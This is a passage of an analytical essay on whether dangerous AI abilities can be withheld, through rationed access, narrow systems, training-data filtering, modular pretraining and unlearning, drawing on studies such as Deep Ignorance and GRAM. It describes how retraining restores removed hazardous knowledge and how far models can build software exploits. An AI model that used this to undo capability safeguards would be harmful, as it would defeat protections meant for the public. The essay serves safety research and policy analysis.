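Rationing an ability also works only until someone else offers it without limits. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That estimate covers general capability, and the gap may be longer for a specific skill such as finding software flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

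Developers can try to widen the gap. Fable's filters also hand over certain requests that look like attempts to train a rival on its answers, which is one of Shevlane's controls on reproduction. But a competitor can develop the same ability through its own research and publish the weights. To keep a dangerous ability from the public permanently, a country would also have to stop people from publishing such weights, at home and abroad.

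Anthropic responds that a few months are worth having if defenders use them. By early June, roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company then invited about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When such an organisation repairs its software, it also protects hospitals and households that never had access to the model.

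The head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws, however, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. Suppose that defenders have 10,000 flaws to fix and can fix 1,500 a month. With a four-month lead, they would fix 6,000 before attackers had an equally good model, and attackers could then look for the other 4,000. With a seven-month lead, they would have time to fix them all. Spending money on engineers who write and install patches might therefore do as much good as another month of rationing. Such spending would also follow from Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience, and defenders would keep the benefit after the lead ran out.

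The defenders' advantage can recur, since each new model gives its first users another few months' head start. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and about 200 had them in June. Expanding its programme reaches more defenders but also gives outsiders more chances to gain access through a password or an employee.

### Who decides

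Companies that choose which defenders get the best tools acquire power over the whole security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security firm without access has to compete with firms that have it. The developers also make money from the choice. OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). This gives a developer reasons to favour a large customer over a small charity with equally vulnerable computers, though it does not prove that the dangers are exaggerated.

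Shevlane anticipated the objection and replied that a government or an independent body could make the decisions by setting rules for the developer, just as legislators rather than shopkeepers decide who is old enough to buy alcohol. He also denied that publishing a model distributes power equally. People who download it are free to use it but gain no say over how others use it. Those who already have power may gain the most, since an employer can use AI to monitor its workers, who cannot use the same system to monitor the employer.

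Shevlane thought that access controls might even restrain a government, and Anthropic has tried to use them that way. Bove reports that the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Department of Defense responded by declaring it a "supply-chain risk". The refusal supports Shevlane's point, but unelected managers decided which uses to refuse, and a different company could have agreed to them.

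The Fable order had the opposite fault. Elected officials were responsible for it, but the letter did not give Anthropic specific reasons. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks for a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Public evidence may be getting harder to find. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that, days before the order, officials told the government's AI testers to stop publishing their evaluations.

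Shevlane suggested a central body that would host many developers' models and apply common rules on who could use which abilities. Anthropic has similarly said that an independent organisation, with members from government and industry, might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI choose most of the people who can use their strongest cyber tools, and the US government helps choose Anthropic's most trusted customers.

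## Do specialised systems perform as well as general ones?

A society that refused general AI would lose little if narrow systems did each job just as well. Published comparisons are hard to interpret, partly because engineers call very different products "specialised". In medicine, the word can refer to a scan reader trained only on mammograms, a general-purpose model tuned on medical text and images, or an unchanged general model with purpose-built software around it. Only the first kind could exist if nobody had ever built a general model, and many comparisons don't include it.

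### Skills that depend on other skills

Even a narrow skill may need fairly broad training. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrates this with an artificial puzzle about parity, which is whether a set of digits contains an odd number of ones. Each example is a row of 68 zeros and ones, with four switches followed by 64 data digits. Each switch is linked to four of the data digits, and the network has to learn which four. If one switch is on, the right answer is the parity of its four digits; if all four are on, it is the parity of all sixteen linked digits.

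The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four small problems and the large one. Of these, 27 learned the large problem within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the large problem alone. None learned it within two billion examples, although their training included up to five times as many examples of it.

The reason is that knowing only some of the digits in a parity problem doesn't help. A network that has found 15 of the 16 digits still does no better than a coin toss, because the last digit is as likely as not to reverse the answer. Training works by small improvements, and here there are almost none to find. There are about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16 digits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Once a network can solve the four-digit problems, it only has to take the parity of four results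 to solve the 16-digit one. Networks with two layers of neurons between input and output learned faster and succeeded more often than networks with one (27 successes against 19), which suggests that the first layer solves the small problems and the second combines them.

Michaud and colleagues describe the puzzle as fairly contrived and do not know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. The extra training data was also not very broad, containing only the ingredients of the hard problem. A developer who knew what a skill depended on could add only those things, so a system that reads scans might be trained on other X-rays but not on tax returns. But nobody knows everything that writing a good discharge letter depends on. Training on a large share of all text supplies many of the ingredients without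 anyone having to identify them.

### Cutting one skill out of a large model

A developer could also train a general model first and then extract the skill it wants. In pruning, engineers estimate how much removing each neuron would change the average penalty on the chosen task, delete the neurons with the smallest effect, and train the remaining network until its performance recovers. In distillation, they train a smaller network to reproduce the large one's output probabilities on the task. For a handwritten 4, the large network might give 90% to 4 and 8% to 9, which gives the small network more information than the correct label alone.

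Pruning a network down to one skill is difficult when its skills share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity problems, then tried to prune away the ability to solve one family while keeping the other. The two abilities often relied on the same neurons. Even when the researchers pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one, although this varied with each network's random starting values. When they first trained the network on the wanted task with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, they could prune more, and retraining no longer recovered the unwanted skill.

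They also tried more natural tasks. One was to recognise only the even digits in a standard collection of handwritten numbers, starting from a network with 2,400 hidden neurons that could read all ten digits. Pruning reached 97% accuracy with smaller networks or less data than distillation or training from scratch, and only pruning did so reliably with fewer than 25 neurons. The other task was predicting Python code with a cut-down version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta. For a given size and amount of new data, the cut-down model did much better than networks trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama. But the comparison leaves out the resources used to train Llama in the first place, which a society without general models would have to supply.

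Researchers removed parts of Llama either at random or by choosing those that seemed least useful. After some retraining, the randomly cut model predicted Python about as well as the other, so the researchers found no distinct group of Python neurons that an engineer could extract.

The researchers used a simple pruning method, and a better one might separate skills more cleanly. They did not optimise the training settings for their language models. They also never tested the pruned digit and language models outside the chosen tasks, so nobody has shown that the pruned Python model is narrow as well as smaller than the original. It may still know some chemistry or history.

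Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether specialised systems can perform as well as general ones. If a general model is a large collection of separate mechanisms, engineers should be able to move the relevant ones into a specialised system that works just as well. If the model instead relies mostly on one common method, narrow systems may never be as strong. The entangled neurons are consistent with either possibility, because separate mechanisms can share neurons.

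### Programming and mathematics contests

In 2024 OpenAI built a specialised system for a programming contest and then overtook it with a more general one. OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company adapted o1, a general reasoning model, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Its engineers trained o1 further on programming and wrote a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. The procedure ran the candidates on test inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs, the same limit as for human contestants.

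Both kinds of specialisation helped. On Codeforces, a website that rates competitors much as chess federations do, the extra training raised the rating from 1673 to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214, better than 98% of competitors. The later general model, o3, reached 2724 without such a procedure. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, close to the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems under the same limit. It scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360, and wrote only about a thousand candidate solutions per problem.

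Much of the difference came from how the models checked their programs. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi scored 362.14, so it had often written a good program but failed to select it for submission. o3 had learned during training to test its own work, for example by writing a slow, simple program and comparing its output with that of a faster one. This is a good example of Sutton's lesson, since learning replaced a strategy that people had designed.

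The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi is much weaker evidence against narrow AI. OpenAI trained o3 with significantly more computation than o1, and the version of o3 that took the olympiad had also learned from more recent data. Neither model was narrow, since o1-ioi was itself a general model with extra training. A better test would compare o3 with a version of o1 that received as much additional training as o3, all of it in programming.

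Purpose-built methods can still help a weaker general model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes a method that reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups.

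Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days.

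A year later, a version of the general model Gemini solved five of six problems and scored 35 points, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' limit of four and a half hours. However, the problems were different from the year before, and the methods were newer. DeepMind had also trained this version further on theorem-proving and given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems, so it was partly specialised.

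The older approach keeps one advantage, which is that a computer can confirm that a Lean proof is valid, while people had to grade Gemini's. An engineer who needs a guarantee that a pacemaker's software never enters a certain state might prefer the checkable proof, even from a system that solves fewer problems. DeepMind has continued to develop both approaches.

### Weather, proteins and genes

Specialised systems are well ahead of general ones in weather forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026), a survey, found that no agent built on a language model matches the specialised systems at numerical prediction. GraphCast, one of the best known of these systems, uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), a test of such systems on the South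 Asian monsoon, GraphCast was trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018 and fine-tuned on later forecasting data. The reconstruction combines observations with a physical model of the atmosphere, so GraphCast benefits from decades of earlier work, as AlphaFold did.

DeepMind's GraphCast produces a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on a single processor. In DeepMind's tests, it beat the main European physics-based forecast on about 90% of the quantities compared. DeepMind trained it in about four weeks on 32 Google processors, each capable of at most 2.75 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations a second. Training therefore took at most about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly 500 to 5,000 times fewer than for a leading general model of early 2025.

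General models are more useful for working with weather data than for predicting the weather. *Zephyrus* (2025) gave language models weather data and tools for analysing it. The models correctly answered 76% to 91% of the easy questions, most of which involved simple data analysis, but failed completely at forecasting the global climate three months ahead, which is difficult for any system. A language model could also read a specialised system's forecast and help a town decide whom to warn. A society without general models would still have the forecast but would lose that help.

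Specialised weather models are less reliable when the weather is unlike anything in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites work in which physics-based models outperformed AI at forecasting record-breaking extremes. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and found that it could no longer forecast the strongest storms accurately. When they removed only those from one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. This narrow skill needed broader data, but those data were still about weather.

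Biology has similar specialised systems, some of them built on others. Mahajan describes BindCraft, a program for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. The best earlier method was to generate hundreds of thousands of random protein fragments, use AlphaFold to predict how each would fit the target, and keep the most promising. BindCraft greatly reduces that work, and neither method needs a general-purpose model. Mahajan accepts, however, that BindCraft may do badly on proteins without a fixed shape or on those that nobody has studied experimentally.

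DeepMind's AlphaGenome (2025) reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements, such as how active a gene will be in a particular tissue. It outperformed the best existing models on 22 of 24 tests of these predictions, and one version took four hours to train. AlphaGenome is broader than some of those models, which predicted only one type of measurement, but it is still limited to genetics. The tests did not include chatbots, so they don't show how far behind one would be.

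A system for one field can also be very large. Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion weights and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual rule of thumb, which multiplies six by the number of weights and the number of letters, puts its training at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least a hundred times as much as GraphCast's. A society that withheld general AI by limiting computation would have to allow for systems like this.

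### Doctors' questions and medical images

For mammograms, the evidence for specialised AI is better than the evidence for general models. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that, in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used a specialised AI system found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and had 44% fewer scans to read. When Qiang Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 on mammograms in August 2025, it detected 63.5% of the cancers and correctly cleared only 52.3% of the images without cancer. Newer general models may do better, but a hospital would want a trial like the Swedish one before relying on them.

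Google's MedGemma models are a harder case because Google made them by training its general Gemma 3 models further on medical data. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the original Gemma and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smallest MedGemma model has four billion weights and can run on one ordinary graphics processor.

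| Task (higher scores are better) | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue samples | 69.8 | 37.1 | 42.7 |
| Retina images | 64.9 | 14.4 | 27.7 |
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 48.1 | 32.6 | 37.0 |
| Skin conditions | 71.8 | 52.5 | 81.0 |
| Medical exam questions | 64.1 | 52.4 | 93.9 |

MedGemma's largest leads over Gemini were on images of tissue samples and retinas, where it had trained on examples from the same collections. It was still ahead on chest X-rays from a collection it had not trained on. Gemini led on skin conditions, and by a wide margin on exam questions, where broad knowledge helps more. Google's team also worked to preserve Gemma's general abilities in MedGemma, so a law that allowed only narrow systems would prohibit it even though it is specialised.

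Other comparisons show a similar division. In *PsychiatryBench*, a larger version of MedGemma was among the best at choosing the correct psychiatric disorder but scored 81.7% on management plans, well behind the leading general models. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that, apart from MedGemma, medical language models did not beat several general ones. It cautions that the general models were often newer and larger, so the result does not mean medical training is useless.

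In medicine, how specialised systems compare with general ones depends on who supplies the questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared anonymous answers to questions from working doctors. The answers came from OpenEvidence, a specialised service for doctors, and three general models. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate, perhaps partly because its answers were usually shorter.

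OpenEvidence ran the survey, and most of the questions came from its own users. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and about 1% completed the evaluation. Its lead in accuracy fell to 14 points on questions from an independent benchmark. Feng and colleagues also discuss a smaller study that found the opposite, in which 12 physicians judged answers to questions that clinicians had put to ChatGPT. In both studies, the questions came from people who already used the kind of system that did better, and who may have learned to ask what it answers well. OpenEvidence also wasn't very narrow, since it answered in prose across 30 medical specialties.

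Specialised systems can need either less or more computation than general ones. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion weights that sorted patients' requests more accurately than two language models about seventy times its size. The comparison was unequal because only the small model had trained on the hospital's own records, but a hospital using such a model would train it that way too. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of clinical systems that run a general model through many steps. These systems were modestly more accurate than the model alone, but in some tests they processed over ten times as much text and took more than twice as long.

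### Narrow tools that general models write

Building a narrow tool can require a general model even if running it does not. For example, DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, which gave AlphaProof far more problems to train on than people had written in Lean by hand.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), by Eser Aygün and colleagues at Google, documents a more direct case. In their system, a language model rewrites a scientific program, a computer runs and scores the new version, and a search procedure decides which version to rewrite next. The system produced 14 programs that, in tests on past data, forecast American Covid-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also produced 40 methods for combining measurements of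 individual cells from different experiments, all of which beat the best human-written method on a public leaderboard. The best of the 40 merged two existing methods and improved on the leading published one by 14%.

The finished programs are narrow. The Covid program only forecasts admissions, and a health department can run it without the language model that wrote it. If a society withdrew its general models, it would keep the program, but people developing the next one would have time to try far fewer ideas. They would also have to maintain the old program themselves as the virus and the hospitals' records changed.

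Withholding general AI can therefore also hold back specialised tools, depending on how it is done. A society that built only narrow systems could not use general models to help make them. Under Aguirre's plan, toolmakers could probably keep using models like those the Google team used in 2025, but not much stronger ones. Under rationing, a government could license toolmakers to use general models and let everyone else have the finished tools. The public would then get most of the benefit of better forecasts and scan readers without access to general AI, although the toolmakers would have to be trustworthy.

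### Where specialists win

Goldfeder and colleagues compare specialised AI to organisms that adapt to one niche and outdo generalists there. Weather forecasting resembles such a niche because it has decades of records in a consistent format, forecasters can soon check their predictions against the actual weather, and they need little information beyond the state of the atmosphere. AlphaFold had similar conditions, and reading mammograms comes fairly close once doctors know which patients developed cancer.

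General models lead in programming contests even though these have exact scoring, so a measurable goal is not enough for specialised systems to win. This may be because contest problems are written in words and can require ideas from almost any part of mathematics or computing. A management plan for a psychiatric patient also depends on context, such as the patient's family, job and other illnesses, and doctors may disagree about which plan is best. Specialised systems seem to do best when a large set of records contains nearly everything relevant to the task, while broadly trained models have the advantage when the relevant knowledge is scattered and mostly in writing.

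The results behind this pattern differ in much besides breadth, so a controlled experiment would be better evidence. Researchers could choose a task such as reading chest X-rays and train several networks with the same total computation, including the computation used to train any model they started from. One network would learn only from chest X-rays, another from all kinds of medical images and text, and a third from a broad mixture like a chatbot's. The researchers would tune each network with equal care, test it on patients from new hospitals, and record what it cost to run.

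Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with larger and larger budgets. The narrowest network might do best at first, then stop improving once it had learned all it could from the available X-rays. If the medical network performed as well as the broad one at every budget, a society could refuse general models without accepting worse X-ray readers. If the broad network performed better, the difference would be part of what the society gave up by refusing general models.

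The smaller versions of this experiment are affordable. Training a network with 10²² FLOP costs around $21,000, since a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour would take about 7,000 hours. At 10²⁵ FLOP, each network would cost about $21 million, and only a few companies and governments could pay for enough of them. Results from the cheaper runs might not hold at the larger scale, because some skills may appear only after a network has learned many others.

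## Can a single capability be kept out of a general model?

General models perform best at work that draws on scattered written knowledge, such as programming or planning a patient's care, so a society might want to keep them and remove only the abilities it fears. A developer can leave the relevant material out of the training data, confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that an operator can switch off, or alter the finished model. How well each method works depends on how separate the unwanted ability is from the wanted ones.

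### Why abilities come together

Transfer happens when a network learns a skill from one task that it can use in another. For example, to continue a mathematical proof, a network has to keep track of what each symbol stands for, and it can use the same skill when it reads a computer program. So even if a developer removes the training material for one task, the network may still learn much of that task from others.

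Test scores suggest that the overlap between capabilities could be large. Epoch AI compared how a range of tests rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation was only slightly higher between tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests (0.79), than between tests of different kinds (0.68).

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If twenty tests were unrelated and varied equally, no such sum would account for much more than a twentieth of the variation. In Epoch's data the best sum accounts for about half, and higher scores on the most heavily weighted tests, from science questions to computer-aided design, all raise it. Epoch estimated many missing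 scores from those of similar models, which may have made the tests look more closely related than they are.

A second factor is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it do relatively well on tests of extended computer work and relatively poorly on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest, hence the title. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, which did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

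Epoch describes two worlds that would produce the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so removing one ability would mean weakening the rest. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models have all of them because customers want them and developers pay for each. A developer could then keep an ability out by not paying for it. Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent explanation, partly because developers spend so much on specialised training data.

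Correlations can't distinguish between the two, because the models differ in age, size and training at once. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, whether or not the tests have anything in common. Better evidence comes from changing one part of a model's training and seeing what else changes.

Claude Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software is the best-known example of an ability that emerged along with a model's other abilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. The company credits the skill to the model's general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found the model a step up from earlier ones. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginners' security exercises. The Institute's tests confirm the skill, but the only evidence for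 its origin is Anthropic's own account. The model's pretraining data presumably also included a good deal about security, so it had relevant material to learn from even without special exercises.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The most thorough public test of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute. The researchers tried to produce language models without knowledge of the biology most relevant to weapons. They worked with harmless stand-in knowledge, measured with a public question set called WMDP-Bio.

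The researchers first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects. A program searched the whole training collection for these terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then judged the rest by meaning, so that an ordinary article mentioning pathogens could be kept. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

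The researchers trained several models from scratch that differed only in their training data and in what the researchers did to them afterwards. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). Training each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, at most 1/400 of the compute used to train a leading general model of early 2025. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, more than 8% of the collection.

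It was hard to test whether the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer on the original four-option questions would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and they wrote a second test that hid the options from the model. The filtered models scored at about chance on the second test. On the multiple-choice test, they showed some knowledge, but less than the unfiltered model.

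The filtered models showed no measurable loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. The filtering also held up when the researchers retrained the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of text. The best methods applied after training withstood less than a tenth as much retraining.

O'Brien and colleagues do not think 10,000 training steps is a lot, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could easily run more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time. The harmless stand-in dataset and its questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset might need rarer expertise. People can sometimes train a removed ability back into a model or supply the missing knowledge from outside documents.

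A company that does not release its model's weights could use that second possibility. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model consult a library of the sensitive material only when it is serving trusted users. A hospital's infectious-disease specialists could then have access to the library, while clerks using the same model would not.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the result by training models on biology documents that another AI had rewritten to include errors, hoping to replace knowledge with misinformation. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

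Filtering also removes useful knowledge, and general tests do not show the loss. The unwanted subjects included viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, which gene therapy researchers use every day. A model that cannot tell one vector from another is safer but of little help to them. The tests of general knowledge left out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlapped so much with the material to be removed, so the scores could hardly have revealed the loss.

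### Confining a subject to a removable part

A developer who wanted one model for the public, another for virologists and a third for security engineers could train each on differently filtered data, but would have to pay for three training runs. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to get all three from one run. Most of them work at AE Studio, a software and research company, and two work at Anthropic.

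Their method, GRAM, adds small side modules to each layer of an ordinary language model, one for every sensitive subject. If *h* is the signal entering a layer's main processing block and E₁ is that block, the layer produces

E₁(*h*) + *m*₂E₂(*h*) + *m*₃E₃(*h*) + …

where each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the training program reaches a virology paper, it switches on the virology module alongside the main block. It always adjusts the module's weights to reduce the penalty, but adjusts the shared weights only some of the time, half of it in the main experiment. Most of what is peculiar to virology therefore collects in the module. On general text the program trains the shared weights, and in a fifth of cases it also switches on a module at random, so that the model learns to work with or without one. Afterwards, an operator removes virology by setting its *m* to 0.

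A small change in the penalty can represent a great deal of learning. If the penalty fell in proportion to *s*⁻⁰·¹, where *s* is the number of training steps, a model halfway through training would have a penalty only 7% higher than a fully trained one. Roland and colleagues therefore measure how far through its training an ordinary model was when it did as well on the same text as the model being tested. A score of 0.6 means that the ordinary model had completed 60% of its training.

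The first test of GRAM used a very small model trained on two million children's stories, with four of the 48 topics treated as sensitive. GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. With an alien-encounter module on and the others off, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, where filtering scored 0.65. Even the filtered score is far from zero, because a model that has never read a story about a deadline still learns from other stories how sentences and stories work. This transfer limits what either method can remove.

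The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again nearly matched filtering, using a fifth of the computation that filtering needed to produce five different models. Its modules also worked together, even though they had never all been switched on at once during training, so four modules could produce 16 (2⁴) different models.

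GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be in any collection the size of the web. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training data. Filtering treated unlabelled virology papers as general text and scored 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to remove, compared with 0.60 for GRAM (lower is better). They think that once labelled papers have made a module good at virology, training on unlabelled ones mostly changes that module too.

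Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *Gradient Routing* (2024) confined what a model with 0.7 billion weights learned from 20 virology-related words to part of the network, then removed that part. Even after retraining on virology, the model's average prediction loss was 0.182 higher on hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on general text, so the probability it gave to the correct next word fragment was typically about 17% and 3% lower, respectively. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. It reports a better balance than data filtering does between what the model lost and what it kept, but the method used computing power less efficiently.

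Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In the larger models, both filtering and GRAM removed more of the unwanted subjects and still kept nearly all the rest. The researchers guess that small models mostly learn how language works, which they can get from any text, while large ones learn more of what only specialist papers contain. If so, facts should be easier to keep out of a leading model than these experiments suggest. But 5 billion weights is small, and nobody has published a comparable test at the leading developers' scale.

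GRAM's permanence has also been tested less severely than filtering's. Roland and colleagues retrained each model on about half a million fragments per subject, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien's group used. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

What GRAM withholds depends on who has the module. A developer that runs the model on its own servers still has the virology module and can ration access by switching it on for a vetted laboratory. If the developer instead deletes the module and publishes the remaining weights, people who download them get a model that largely lacks the virology knowledge, so the developer doesn't have to rely on a filter or a promise to withhold it.

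### Removing it afterwards

Unlearning would be the cheapest method because a developer could apply it to an existing model, but it remains the weakest. Roland and colleagues tested a version that trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token whenever the text concerns a forbidden subject. The model seemed to have lost the knowledge, but a little retraining restored most of it.

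O'Brien and colleagues got a similar result with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted material. It matched filtering at first, and did better on multiple-choice questions, but it quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own records could therefore undo the protection by accident.

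Methods applied after training seem to hide knowledge without erasing it. Similarly, the skills that Michaud and colleagues pruned often came back with retraining. These methods can still be worth adding to filtering. In O'Brien's tests, filtering and circuit breaking together resisted several kinds of attack better than either did alone, though they did not resist every combination of attacks.

### Facts, skills and software flaws

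Filtering training data works best on knowledge that only a few documents contain. The mutations that let a particular virus spread through the air appear in specialist papers, and a developer can find most of those papers and leave them out. But a model can learn other skills, such as planning, checking its own work and noticing when an assumption fails, from almost any sustained piece of reasoning. To filter out these skills, a developer would have to remove most of the text that makes the model useful.

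Computer security involves both facts and skills. The known flaws in one make of router are facts, but finding an unreported flaw is a skill that overlaps heavily with good programming. Suppose a hospital asks a model to check its appointment software. The model reads the code, notices that the programmer assumed no surname would exceed 50 letters, works out what would happen if one did, and rewrites the line. An attacker needs every step except the last. A model that could not do those earlier steps would be a poor programmer, and it would leave the same kind of flaw in its own code.

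Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no way to separate capabilities that overlap this much. Their cybersecurity module does not show that such a separation is possible. They trained the module on research papers about security and the main block on a large collection of ordinary code. Switching the module off made the model worse at predicting text from the security literature, but they did not test whether it could still find a flaw in a program.

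Attackers also need to turn a flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of something. Exploit-building looks like a better place to divide the skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits and then link the pieces into a complete attack. The division is not clean, because defenders sometimes build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, but most programmers never need to.

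Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, which is weaker on that side and which it also did not train on security tasks. The model's *System Card* (2026) compares it with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, in tests that Anthropic ran with its filters off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source software: targets where the model at least caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
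| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks with many stages: share completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 finds flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 but is clearly worse at exploiting them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes this weakness partly to Anthropic's avoiding the relevant training. That is plausible, because Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many other tasks. But Mythos Preview became very good at exploits without security training either, so the gap may come more from differences in size or other training than from what Anthropic left out.

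Without deliberate security training, Opus 5 produced about fifty times as many complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. If general improvement can cause such an increase, a developer who avoids security exercises may keep the skill out of one model and still see it appear in the next.

A model that is weak at writing exploits can still be harmful. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and found it about as capable as the two Mythos models. It took over one network from start to finish in eight of ten attempts. The networks contained common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, and an attacker who finds a reused password may not need a new exploit. The networks also had no active defenders.

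Anthropic says that while training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning that it tried to lower these without lowering the others. Anthropic did not explain the method in its announcement or say how much difference the effort made.

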